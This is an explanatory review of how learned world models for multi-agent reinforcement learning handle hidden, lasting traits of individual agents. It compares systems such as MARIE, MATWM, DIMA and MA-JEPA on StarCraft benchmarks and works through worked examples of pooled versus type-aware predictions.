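# Latent traits of individual agents in learned world models of multi-agent systems

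## What is a world model of many agents, and what is a latent trait?

A world model is a learned simulator. It predicts an environment's next state from the current state and the actions taken, and usually predicts a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Engineers train world models on recorded behaviour and then use them to try out decisions that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to try for real. Many of the best-known examples come from robotics and video games, where a single agent acts among objects. A multi-agent system, such as a road full of drivers or a market full of traders, contains other decision-makers too, and what happens next depends partly on what they are like. A latent trait is a lasting property of one agent, such as a skill or a preference, that shapes its behaviour and that nobody observes directly. Researchers who study latent traits in world models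 ask whether a network can infer them from recorded behaviour, and whether doing so improves predictions and decisions.

### A planner and eight residents

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small problem that already contains most of the difficulty. Eight residents have fixed homes on an eight-by-eight grid. In each round a planner places five facilities, and the residents visit them or stay away. The planner can see where the residents live but not their preferences, which differ from one resident to another. Its score is the total number of visits. Zhang and colleagues call the planner the principal, meaning a decision-maker that sets rules or incentives for a population, and they call the residents background agents.

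Reinforcement learning trains such a planner by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the training loop. The agent, here the planner, observes the state of the environment, which consists of the homes, the current facilities and perhaps last round's visits. It takes an action by choosing five sites. The environment then moves to its next state and returns a reward, the number of visits, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts. Formally, the policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. An episode is one run of the loop, from a starting state to an end point or a step limit.

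The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, two rounds of 20 visits each are worth 20 + 18 = 38.

### How a world model saves real trials

Trial and error takes many trials here, because the planner has about 7.6 million placements to choose from if the five facilities are alike and no two can share a square. In a real town, each trial would mean building five facilities and waiting to see who visits them. With a world model, the planner can run most of the trials in simulation.

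*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a world model. An encoder turns raw observations, such as camera images, into a short vector that keeps the information needed for prediction. An early model by Ha and Schmidhuber compressed 64-by-64-pixel frames into 32 numbers. A transition model takes the vector and an action and predicts the next vector. A reward predictor estimates the reward from the vector. Many models also have a decoder, which turns the vector back into an image, but MuZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess and Atari games, has none. Training compares each prediction with the next entry in a recorded trajectory and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

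The policy can then train inside the model, starting from a recorded state. The policy picks an action, the transition model predicts the next state, and the reward predictor estimates the reward. The policy then picks its next action from the predicted state, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. This sequence is called an imagined rollout. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the expected return, much as it would with real rewards.

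Training on imagined experience can greatly reduce the amount of real experience a system needs. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 16 steps, while a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that lie further ahead. On DMLab, a suite of 30 three-dimensional tasks, Dreamer outperformed two earlier systems after 100 million frames. Those systems had used a billion steps, though their designers had not been trying to save data. Dreamer still gathers new experience as it learns. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings, without interacting with the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.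 The researchers have robots in mind, because a half-trained robot can be unsafe, and the same concern applies to a system that plans towns.

Training a policy on a model's rollouts has a drawback, which Zidan and colleagues call model bias. Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so small errors accumulate. Worse, the policy can learn to exploit them. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that one street corner is popular, training will push the policy towards that corner. One remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from real states.

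### When other agents act too

In the planner's town the residents also act, and their actions change the state. The usual formal description of such a situation is a Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of possible states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule for how the state changes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, with no need for the earlier history. The rule takes in the joint action, one action from every agent:

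p(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

This is the probability of the next state s′, given the state s and the actions of agents 1 to N. The number of possible joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of the eight residents can step in four directions or stay put, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations for a single step. A model also can't simply treat the agents one at a time. Cavolowsky (2025), in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of two quadcopters carrying one heavy load together. The downwash from each disturbs the other, so the motion of either depends on what both do.

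Agents also rarely see the whole state. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a partially observable Markov game, in which each agent receives its own observation of the state and chooses its action from that. A resident, for example, might know only which facilities stand on nearby streets. Such an agent can do better by remembering what it saw earlier, because two different states may look identical at any one moment.

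The environment that one agent faces can also change over time because other agents change their behaviour, which is called non-stationarity. Suppose several residents learn that the library is crowded in the first round and begin to avoid it. A planner that repeats its old placement now gets fewer visits, even though the grid is the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can shift even if its own policy and the game stay fixed, and that the convergence guarantees of ordinary single-agent algorithms then no longer hold.

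Non-stationarity and hidden traits are easy to confuse because both make other agents hard to predict. In the facility task of Zhang and colleagues, the residents follow fixed rules, so more observations of the same residents reduce the planner's uncertainty about them. If the residents were learning, old observations could mislead the planner because the residents' behavior may have changed.

Many researchers deal with partial observation and non-stationarity through centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm may use information from every agent during training, usually in a simulator, but each agent must act on its own history alone once training ends. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that the idea is "quite vague" and treats anything the agents will lack during execution as centralised, from other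 agents' policies to a joint estimate of future reward. A common design, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives each agent an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions from the agent's own history, while the critic estimates returns using all agents' observations and actions. Only training requires the critic, so the agents can act without this extra information afterwards.

Engineers who build a simulator set the traits of its agents, so training can use them freely. During execution the traits are no longer available, and an agent that depends on them has to infer them from the behaviour it has observed so far.

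### Where the traits enter

The transition rule above assumes that someone supplies all the actions. The planner controls only its own. Write a₀ for the planner's action and let agents 1 to N be the residents. To predict the next state, the planner has to replace each resident's action with a guess about how that resident acts, which is to say with a policy, and the policy depends on a hidden trait m:

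p(s′ | s, a₀, m₁, …, m_N) = Σ p(s′ | s, a₀, a₁, …, a_N) × π₁(a₁ | s, a₀, m₁) × … × π_N(a_N | s, a₀, m_N)

The sum runs over every joint action the residents might take. Each term is the probability that the residents choose that action multiplied by the probability that it leads to s′.

Suppose two neighbours have a new library at the end of their street, and each decides independently whether to visit. A resident who likes books visits with probability 0.9, and any other resident with probability 0.2. The chance that both visit is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if both like books, 0.18 if one does, and 0.04 if neither does. The map and the planner's action are the same in all three cases, which differ only in the residents' traits.

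The traits in the formula carry no time index because they stay fixed while the state changes. The multiplication is valid only if residents choose independently of one another, given the state and the traits. Two friends who always go to the library together would violate this condition unless the state included their friendship. The formula simplifies a version by Zhang and colleagues, who let traits affect the outcome of an action as well as the choice of it. That makes sense for skills, since a good builder and a bad one may both decide to build a house but get different results.

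Researchers also call the encoder's vector a latent state, because it is a hidden quantity inside a model. Unlike a latent trait, this vector summarises the whole situation and changes at every step. It may contain clues about who likes books, but the basic design of a world model doesn't keep those clues separate or attach them to a particular resident.

### Traits, mental states and strategies

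A resident might set off for the library because they love books or because they believe it is open today. Their love of books is a latent trait, while their belief that the library is open is a mental state, a short-lived hidden condition such as a current belief or goal. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that uses this distinction to predict what an agent will do next. One part of the network summarises the agent's past episodes as its "character". Another part uses the character and the current episode so far to summarise the agent's mental state. The split relies on the assumption that agents carry no memory from one episode to the next, so anything that shows up across episodes must belong to the character.

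This distinction is clear in a simulation because the simulation resets between episodes. A week of low spirits in a person is hard to classify because human life has no such resets.

"Strategy" is the most loosely used of these terms. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that some authors use it to mean policy, and that usage causes the least confusion. A policy, or strategy, is the complete rule that links what an agent observes to what it does. A trait is one of the things the rule depends on. An agent's policy can change while its trait stays the same, as when a book lover learns to avoid the crowded first round. Agents with different traits can also behave the same way. Two residents with opposite tastes may do so if the library is the only facility within reach.

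### Five ways in which agents can differ

Researchers call agents heterogeneous when they differ in what they observe, what they can do, what they want or how they decide. Hu and colleagues define five types of heterogeneity exactly, one for each function in the game that can vary from agent to agent. Under these definitions, a difference in a single situation is enough to make two agents heterogeneous, but Hu and colleagues also measure the degree of difference with a "heterogeneity distance".

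Whether a difference stays hidden depends on the observer. The last column of the table assumes an observer who records every state and action, as in the experiments of Rabinowitz and colleagues. The first four examples come from a test that Hu and colleagues ran with agents moving towards landmarks.

| Type | What differs | Example | Hidden from the observer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent perceives of the overall state | Two groups receive the same readings in a different order | Yes: the record contains the state, not the agent's view of it |
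| Response transition | How the agent's own state changes in response to the state and actions of the whole system | Agents have different top speeds | Only until the agents move at full speed |
| Effect transition | How the agent changes everything else | One group pushes nearby objects away, the other pulls them in | Only until the agents come near other objects |
| Objective | The agent's reward function | Agents have to reach different landmarks | Yes, unless the record includes each agent's rewards |
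| Policy | What the agent does, given the same observation | Of two residents with the same view, one walks to the library and one stays at home | Partly: the actions are visible, the rule behind them is not |

A planner who records only where residents end up has trouble telling ability from preference. A resident who never reaches the library on the hill may dislike books or be unable to manage the climb, and both explanations predict the same behaviour until the planner moves the library downhill.

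Heterogeneity and latent traits overlap, but agents can differ in ways that are not latent, as a drone and a truck visibly do. They can also share a latent trait, as all eight residents might share a dislike of hills. Some traits fit poorly into Hu and colleagues' five types of heterogeneity. Patience, for example, is plausibly a lasting human trait, and its nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the discount rate. Rabinowitz and colleagues let each agent have its own discount rate. Hu and colleagues leave discount rates out of their types because they think such differences mostly reflect the design of the algorithm, so an impatient agent would count as different only through its policy.

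Policies, however, can differ for reasons unrelated to lasting traits. In battles from the video game StarCraft, Hu and colleagues found that units of the same type took on different roles during training because of how they interacted with their surroundings. An observer who mistook a unit's role for a lasting trait might well predict the wrong behaviour in the next battle.

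## Do current multi-agent world models treat agents as interchangeable?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that many world models treat agents as homogeneous. They are partly right. Most current multi-agent world models use one set of network weights for all agents (parameter sharing). Those weights can still produce different predictions for different agents, because each agent has its own observations and history. But the best-known designs have no component that infers another agent's lasting traits. Their designers have had little need for one, because the usual tests are cooperative games in which the learning algorithm controls the whole team.

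### How MARIE works

*Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presented MARIE, the first multi-agent world model built on a Transformer. A Transformer is the type of network behind modern chatbots, and it predicts the next symbol, or token, in a sequence. Newer systems have overtaken MARIE, but its parts are easy to tell apart, so it is useful for seeing what agents share.

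The researchers tested MARIE on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent commands one unit and sees only that unit's surroundings. The example below follows one prediction step in a battle with three marines on the learner's side.

1. A tokeniser converts each marine's observation, which is a list of numbers, into 16 tokens. An encoder network produces 16 vectors, and the tokeniser replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512 vectors. All three marines use the same encoder and the same codebook.
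2. The marine's action becomes a 17th token, so the team produces 3 × 17 = 51 tokens.
3. A second network, the Perceiver, compresses the 51 tokens into three vectors, one for each marine. It has one query per marine, a vector that determines how much each token counts towards that marine's summary of the team.
4. The Transformer takes in one marine's tokens and summaries up to the present. It predicts the 16 tokens of that marine's next observation one at a time, along with the marine's reward and the chance that the episode continues. It does the same for the other two marines, with the same weights.
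5. A decoder turns the predicted tokens back into an observation. The policy, whose weights the marines also share, picks each marine's next action from it, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 steps.

The third step accounts for how agents affect one another. Whether an enemy survives the next second depends on how many marines are shooting at it, and one marine's tokens do not contain that information. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed the Perceiver, the win rate barely changed in a battle with three agents but fell clearly with larger teams. They also tried a single model that predicts the whole team's observations as one long sequence. It did well with two agents but needed far more data with more than three. It also had at least four times as many parameters and took over twice as long to train.

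MARIE's tokeniser, Transformer and policy treat the marines as interchangeable. If two marines swapped their entire sequences, the networks' predictions for them would swap too. The Perceiver is a partial exception, because each of its queries belongs to a fixed place in the team. In the usual Perceiver design the queries are learned weights, so training could give the first marine a different kind of summary from the second. The trained Perceiver showed some sign of this. One part weighted the tokens almost identically for every agent, but another used a different pattern for each.

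### What the other models share

Whether agents share weights is a separate question from whether they share information, and this distinction explains most of the disagreement among later papers about how to describe MAMBA. Egorov and Shpilman (2022) introduced MAMBA in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extending an earlier version of Dreamer to many agents. Its central equation updates a separate hidden state for each agent, using the same weights for all of them and a message that combines information from the whole team. One later paper calls MAMBA centralised, which fits the shared information. Another says that it gives each agent an independent world model, which fits the separate hidden states. A third describes local models with shared parameters, which fits the shared weights.

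MAMBA's agents keep exchanging messages after training, but the agents in two systems from 2026 do not. In *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that mixing information from several agents creates spurious correlations between their latent states. Their system, DMAWM, has agent modules that each process one agent's local information, and a shared environment module that generates imagined rollouts. They train the environment module to reproduce the separation between agents, so that a policy receives the same kind of latent state in imagination as in the real game.

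Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) pursue the same aim with a different method in *MA-JEPA*. Each agent runs its own copy of a local world model, with shared weights but a separate history. A joint predictor, used only during training, takes in every agent's local state and action and predicts an embedding of each agent's next observation. An embedding is a vector that summarises the observation, so the model need not preserve details that are useful only for reconstructing the original. The local model then processes the predicted embedding exactly as it would process a real one.

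*Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DIMA, which pools agents the most, using a single model to predict the state of the whole environment. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing random noise in stages. DIMA takes one agent's action into account at each stage, so its prediction becomes more precise as it adds actions. In one test, six agents each moved one joint of a simulated running robot. After a million steps, DIMA's average return was 5,643, compared with 1,738 for MARIE.

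Zhang, Li and colleagues train DIMA so that the order in which it processes the agents' actions makes no difference. This property, called permutation invariance, is much weaker than treating the agents as interchangeable. If a robot's front and back legs are separate agents, the model should predict the same next state whichever leg's action it processes first, but the robot would move differently if the legs traded actions.

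MATWM, by contrast, pools very little information across agents. Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use one world model for all agents, but it predicts each agent's future from that agent's information alone. An added network, the teammate predictor, estimates what the other agents will do. Each agent also has its own policy.

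The clearest exception to parameter sharing is SeqWM, by Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models*. Each robot has a world model with its own weights. The robots plan in turn. The first uses its model to choose a series of actions, then sends those actions and their predicted results to the second, which plans around them, and so on. In a physical test, two four-legged robots using the system pushed a large box together and took turns passing through a narrow gate.

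| Model | What the agents share | What sets one agent apart |
|---|---|---|
| MAMBA (2022) | World-model weights and messages | Its observations and hidden state |
| MARIE (2024) | Weights of the tokeniser, Transformer and policy; pooled team information | Its observations and actions; its Perceiver query |
| MATWM (2025) | World-model weights | Its history, policy and action numbers |
| DIMA (2025) | One model of the whole state; policy weights | Its observation and action |
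| SeqWM (2025) | Messages about plans | Its own world model |
| DMAWM (2026) | An environment module | Its local information, which an agent module processes separately |
| MA-JEPA (2026) | Weights of the local model, joint predictor and policy | Its observations and history |

### Why designers share weights

Sharing one model across agents gives it more training data. In a battle with eight marines, 100,000 steps of play can yield up to 800,000 steps of individual experience. A shared model learns from all of them, while each of eight separate models would learn from at most 100,000. A marine that has never been caught alone in a corner still benefits from the recordings of one that has. This advantage depends on the agents being alike in the relevant ways, as identical marines are.

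Sharing also keeps the model small. A shared model of local dynamics has the same number of weights for three marines as for thirty, while separate models would need ten times as many for thirty. In principle, a shared model can also handle extra agents without new weights, although some designs lose this benefit, such as MARIE's Perceiver, which has a fixed number of queries.

It is harder to say how much of these systems' success comes from sharing weights between agents. MARIE and its single-sequence variant differed in how they divided up the prediction, but both used one set of weights. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of passing information between agents in models of equal size. Predictions were about equally accurate when the model combined all the agents' information at once and when the agents passed it along in turn, and clearly worse when each agent had only its own. This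 is evidence for sharing information, but neither experiment compared shared with separate weights while keeping everything else the same.

### How shared weights can produce different behaviour

A network with fixed weights is a function, and a function can return different outputs for different inputs. For agent i, a shared model computes something like

prediction for agent i = f(oᵢ, hᵢ, cᵢ)

where oᵢ is the agent's current observation, hᵢ is its history and cᵢ is an optional identity code, a number or vector that labels the agent much as a shirt number labels a footballer. The function f is the same for everyone. Two agents can receive different predictions if they differ in any of the three inputs.

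The observation alone is often enough for a shared policy to treat agents differently. For example, one policy can learn different actions for a marine with full health and a marine close to death. Zhao and colleagues saw even physically similar robots divide the work, with one pushing the box forward while the other steered it. Those robots had separate weights, but a shared policy could produce the same division if it learned to push from one side of the box and steer from the other.

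A shared network can use agents' histories to distinguish between agents that look the same in the current observation. Suppose two residents of the planner's town live next door to each other, and one has visited the library in nine of the last ten rounds and the other in two. With these records, the network can predict a visit with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Without them, and with nothing else to tell the two apart, it has to make the same prediction for both. If such residents are equally common, the best single prediction is 0.55, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

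In practice, the histories in these models are short. Kaplowitz and colleagues reset MA-JEPA's histories at the start of each episode. MARIE begins an imagined rollout from one recorded moment, so little or none of the agents' earlier behaviour reaches the model. Short histories do no harm if everything important about a unit is visible on the battlefield. But if a unit has a lasting trait that isn't visible, the model must infer it again in every episode.

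### What an identity code can and cannot do

Identity codes let the network store facts about each agent in its weights, which helps when the history is too short to reveal them. MATWM uses an unusually simple code that gives each agent its own set of action numbers. If every agent has three possible actions, the first agent's are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the second agent's are 3, 4 and 5, and so on. An input of 4 then identifies both the agent and its action.

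Deihim and colleagues tested how much this helps by removing it. In Cooperative Pong, where two agents keep a ball in play and both see the whole board, the median score fell from 54.5 to 38.4. In a StarCraft battle with three marines per side, the win rate barely changed, from 83% to 84%. They suggest that each StarCraft observation already identifies the agent it belongs to, because that agent's own data come first. The Pong result is less certain because the full system's scores had a standard deviation of 25 across the four training runs.

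Other designers leave out agent codes. MA-JEPA has none, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave MARIE's policy an agent number on only one of 13 StarCraft maps, where each of two units had up to 70 possible actions.

An identity code works only for agents that were present during training. Suppose a network learns the habits of a town's eight residents under the codes 1 to 8, and its weights come to link code 3 with frequent trips to the library. If a ninth resident moves in, the network's predictions for code 9 are arbitrary because it has no training examples with that code. Giving the newcomer code 3 would only attribute the old resident's habits to them, because the weights link that code to those habits.

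SeqWM has a stronger form of the same problem. Each robot has its own model, which can learn that robot's lasting peculiarities, such as a weak motor, but a new robot has no trained model. To make useful predictions about a new agent, a model needs an input that describes that agent, such as a summary of its past behavior.

### How well the shared models perform

In September 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues reported results for MA-JEPA on eight StarCraft maps, with a fixed number of real game steps for each map. For comparison, they also ran another world model, DMAWM, and three model-free algorithms, MAPPO, QMIX and MAT, which learn from real experience without a world model. The table gives the average percentage of games won over up to three training runs, with 100 test games per run. The last column shows the best of the three model-free algorithms on each map.

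| Battle (the learner's units first) | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers against 1 spine crawler | 100,000 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 100,000 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 31.3 |
| 8 marines against 8 marines | 100,000 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 |
| 7 marines, 2 marauders and a medivac against the same | 100,000 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 20.7 |
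| 7 zealots against 32 banelings | 100,000 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 77.0 |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 100,000 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 200,000 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 400,000 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

MA-JEPA and DMAWM perform about equally well. MA-JEPA scores higher on four of the eight maps, lower on three and the same on one, and averages 84% to DMAWM's 86%. MA-JEPA's largest lead, on the last map, is also the least reliable, because DMAWM's results there had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. Both world models score far higher than the model-free algorithms on most maps, although those algorithms would do better with more steps than this test allowed.

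Kaplowitz and colleagues did not run MARIE, but in its own tests, with the same budgets, MARIE won 24% of games on the map with the colossi and 47% on the last map. These figures are medians from a separate set of runs, so the comparison is rough.

The battle with marines, marauders and a medivac is the most relevant to whether these models treat agents as interchangeable. Marines and marauders shoot, while the medivac is an aircraft that heals its teammates. MA-JEPA controls all ten units with one set of weights and no identity codes, and it wins 91% of games. Shared weights therefore don't prevent it from controlling units with very different jobs. MA-JEPA's worst result relative to DMAWM came when it controlled three identical stalkers against four zealots. To win, the stalkers must repeatedly approach, shoot and retreat. The researchers suspect this cycle takes longer than MA-JEPA's imagined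 rollouts, which last only five steps.

### Visible types and scripted opponents

A shared model can handle the mixed team because StarCraft makes the differences between units visible. According to Kaplowitz and colleagues, a unit's observation includes the positions, health, shields and types of the allies and enemies in view. Unit type is therefore an observed trait, not a latent one, and the network does not have to infer from behaviour that a teammate is a medivac.

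Real agents seldom come with such labels. If some marines in each battle were timid and fled at half health while others kept fighting, they would all still have the same type label in the observation. A model could tell the timid marines from the others only by their earlier behavior.

The enemy army has no latent trait to infer either. The game's built-in AI controls it, and in the comparison above Kaplowitz and colleagues set this AI to difficulty level 7 for the baseline systems. The learner does not control these opponents, but they follow the same program in every battle, so a world model can learn their responses in the same way it learns how far a unit moves in one step. If the difficulty level varied between battles and the observation left it out, the level would be a latent trait, and a few seconds of the enemy's play would help the model predict what came next.

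Zhao and colleagues include a similar case with robots, in which two act as sheepdogs and drive a third, the sheep, into a pen. The dogs exchange plans with each other, but the sheep sends them nothing, so their models have to predict its movements as part of the environment. SeqWM quickly reached a success rate near 100% on this task in simulation. The task had only one sheep, so the dogs did not have to handle a flock of both bold and nervous sheep.

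### Teammates under control and people who are not

The planner has to guess the residents' policies, but in a cooperative benchmark the learning algorithm already has all the teammates' policies because it is training them. When MARIE, DIMA or MA-JEPA simulates a battle or a running robot, the algorithm feeds each agent's predicted observation or state into the current policy and samples an action. It doesn't need to infer whether a teammate is bold or timid, because any boldness is already in the weights of the policy it runs.

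Control over the teammates also greatly reduces the problem of non-stationarity. Egorov and Shpilman note that recorded experience quickly goes out of date in a multi-agent game, but a world model can start an imagined rollout from an old recorded state using the agents' current policies.

Most of these systems also assume that all agents share one reward and therefore have the same goal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explored SeqWM in competitive or mixed-motive settings.

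None of this holds for a planner dealing with residents, or for a self-driving car among human drivers. The car's algorithm has no access to the other drivers' policies or plans, so a predictor has to supply their actions at every imagined step. There is also no reason to assume that the drivers all want the same thing. If the predictor treats an impatient driver as an average one, the car may learn in imagination to pull out in front of drivers who won't slow down. The social world model of Zhang, Huang and colleagues is meant to address this by inferring the other agents' traits.

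Among the cooperative systems, MATWM comes closest to this situation. It trains each agent in separate imagined rollouts, which soon diverge. One agent may be imagining a fight on the left while its teammate is imagining a retreat, so the teammate's action in its own rollout would make no sense in the first agent's. A teammate predictor therefore uses only the first agent's observations to estimate what each teammate would do in the situation that agent imagines. Deihim and colleagues write that the shared world model treats other agents like "any other non-deterministic entity", such as an enemy in an Atari game.

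Predicting teammates mattered a great deal in some games. Removing the predictor cut MATWM's win rate from 65% to 0% in the battle with eight marines per side and from 74% to 0% in the battle against the banelings. With three marines per side, the win rate fell only from 83% to 65%, and in Cooperative Pong the score rose slightly, from 54.5 to 56.3. Deihim and colleagues think the Pong players mostly need to follow the ball.

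Even so, the predictor has an easier task than a planner or a car would. It learns from recordings of its teammates' true actions and is tested with the same teammates it was trained on. Those teammates keep learning, so Deihim and colleagues train the world model mainly on recent experience. The predictor has a separate output for each position in the team, but no part of it distinguishes a teammate's lasting habits from its response to the current situation. If a new agent took over one of those positions, the predictor would still base its predictions on the habits of the teammate who held it during training.

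## What does a model lose when it ignores hidden differences between agents?

A model that ignores hidden differences between agents can predict a population's average behaviour exactly and still be badly wrong about nearly every agent in it. An example small enough to work out by hand shows where the errors appear.

### Two kinds of resident at a fork

Every morning, each resident of the planner's town comes to a fork where the left road leads to the library and the right road to the park. Half the residents turn left with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The two types look the same, and given a resident's type, their choices on different mornings are independent.

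A pooled model ignores the types and always predicts a left turn with probability 0.5. For a resident with no recorded history, no model can do better. A model that tracks types also starts at 0.5, but it updates after each observation. A library-goer is nine times as likely to turn left as a park-goer. After one left turn, the probability that the resident is a library-goer therefore rises from 0.5 (the prior) to 0.9 (the posterior), and the prediction for the next morning is

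0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After two left turns the odds are 81 to 1 and the prediction is 0.89. The pooled model still predicts 0.5.

The pooled model does even worse over a long rollout. If it draws the turn on each of ten mornings independently, the number of left turns has a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The true variance is 16 + 0.9 = 16.9. The 16 comes from the difference between types: library-goers average nine left turns and park-goers one, so each type's average is 4 away from the overall mean of 5, and 4² = 16. The 0.9 comes from chance variation within each type, which is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1.

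| Left turns in ten mornings | Pooled model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1% | 37% |
| 2 to 8 | 98% | 26% |
| 9 or 10 | 1% | 37% |

In the pooled model's rollouts, nearly everyone divides their mornings between the two roads. Most real residents almost always take the same one.

A test of first-morning predictions would miss this error. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, make the same point with two coins, a fair one and one that always lands the same way, though nobody knows which way. Each has a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but someone who wants as many heads as possible should start with the second coin, because one toss shows whether to keep using it. In simulated choices between two uncertain options, predicting many steps ahead instead of one cut the reward lost to bad choices by up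 to 60%.

Mittal and colleagues also derive how much information a model loses by drawing the steps independently. The loss is the sum, over all steps, of the information the earlier steps provide about the current one. For ten mornings at the fork, the loss is about 4.3 bits, so the pooled model gives a typical resident's record about a twentieth of the probability it should.

### When the mix of residents changes

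Now suppose the planner sends out text reminders about the library. They raise one type's visits by 0.4 a week and lower the other type's by 0.2, because those residents find them annoying. If a share p of the population belongs to the first type, the average effect is

0.4p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.2

When a population is split evenly between the two types, reminders add 0.10 visits per resident. They add 0.28 when 80% of residents are of the first type, and they reduce visits when fewer than a third are. A pooled model trained on the evenly split population would predict a gain of 0.10 in every town and be wrong wherever the mix differs, even though each type reacts to reminders the same way everywhere.

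A model with types still has to estimate the new mix, but it can reuse what it has learned about each type's reaction. It also lets the planner send reminders only to the first type, which would raise the average gain in the even town from 0.10 to 0.20.

### Memory can do the same job

A model doesn't necessarily need a variable for an agent's type. At the fork, everything useful in a resident's history fits into one number, the count of left turns minus the count of right turns. If that number is d, the odds that the resident is a library-goer are 9ᵈ to 1. A recurrent network, which carries a vector of fixed size from one step to the next, could store d in that vector and make exactly the right predictions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that a network trained on many related tasks learns to keep sufficient statistics in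 its memory, meaning a summary of the past that preserves everything relevant to prediction, and then behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule.

Such a network can also produce correct rollouts, as long as it adds each imagined move to the history. It first draws left or right with equal probability. If it draws left, the probability of a left turn the next morning is 0.82, rising to 0.89 after a second left. Most imagined residents soon settle into one type, and the variance of the number of left turns over ten mornings is 16.9. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) describes this step-by-step generation as equivalent to sampling a hidden parameter from the posterior.

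The equivalence rests on de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the observations does not affect their probability. Any infinite exchangeable sequence can be modelled as drawing a hidden quantity once, then drawing each observation independently given that quantity. So at the fork, we can't tell from predictions alone whether a model contains a named trait or just a good memory. Behaviour that changes with practice or mood is not exchangeable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

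Networks can learn to do this in practice. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested small networks on puzzles with known exact answers. In one, the network had to use noisy signals to track a hidden state that kept switching among five values. Over 20 observations, the length used in training, the uncertainty of a Transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. Over 50 observations, the error rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small.

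The type of network matters. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, was almost exact when the hidden quantity stayed fixed, as a latent trait does, but failed when the hidden state kept changing, as a mental state does. It also failed when it had to look up one of many earlier items, which resembles recalling what a particular resident did last week. All these networks trained on a practically unlimited supply of new sequences, whereas a town of eight residents provides only eight examples of a resident.

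*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to games between agents. Its agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half the opponents were other learners. The rest followed fixed rules set by five random probabilities, such as the chance of cooperating after both players had defected. These probabilities are effectively latent traits. The agents received no label for their opponent, but one version used a sequence model as its world model. It learned to infer a fixed opponent's rule from its moves and find the best response within a single game.

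### What an explicit trait could add

One possible benefit of sampling a trait once and holding it fixed is that an imagined library-goer remains a library-goer for the whole rollout. A model that relies on memory has to keep inferring the type from its own predictions, so its errors affect later inferences. It avoids drift only if today's prediction equals the average of tomorrow's possible predictions. The fork satisfies this condition, since 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5, but Mittal and colleagues show that some Transformers designed for exchangeable data do not guarantee it. Without that guarantee, even a small bias could slowly turn imagined library-goers into average residents.

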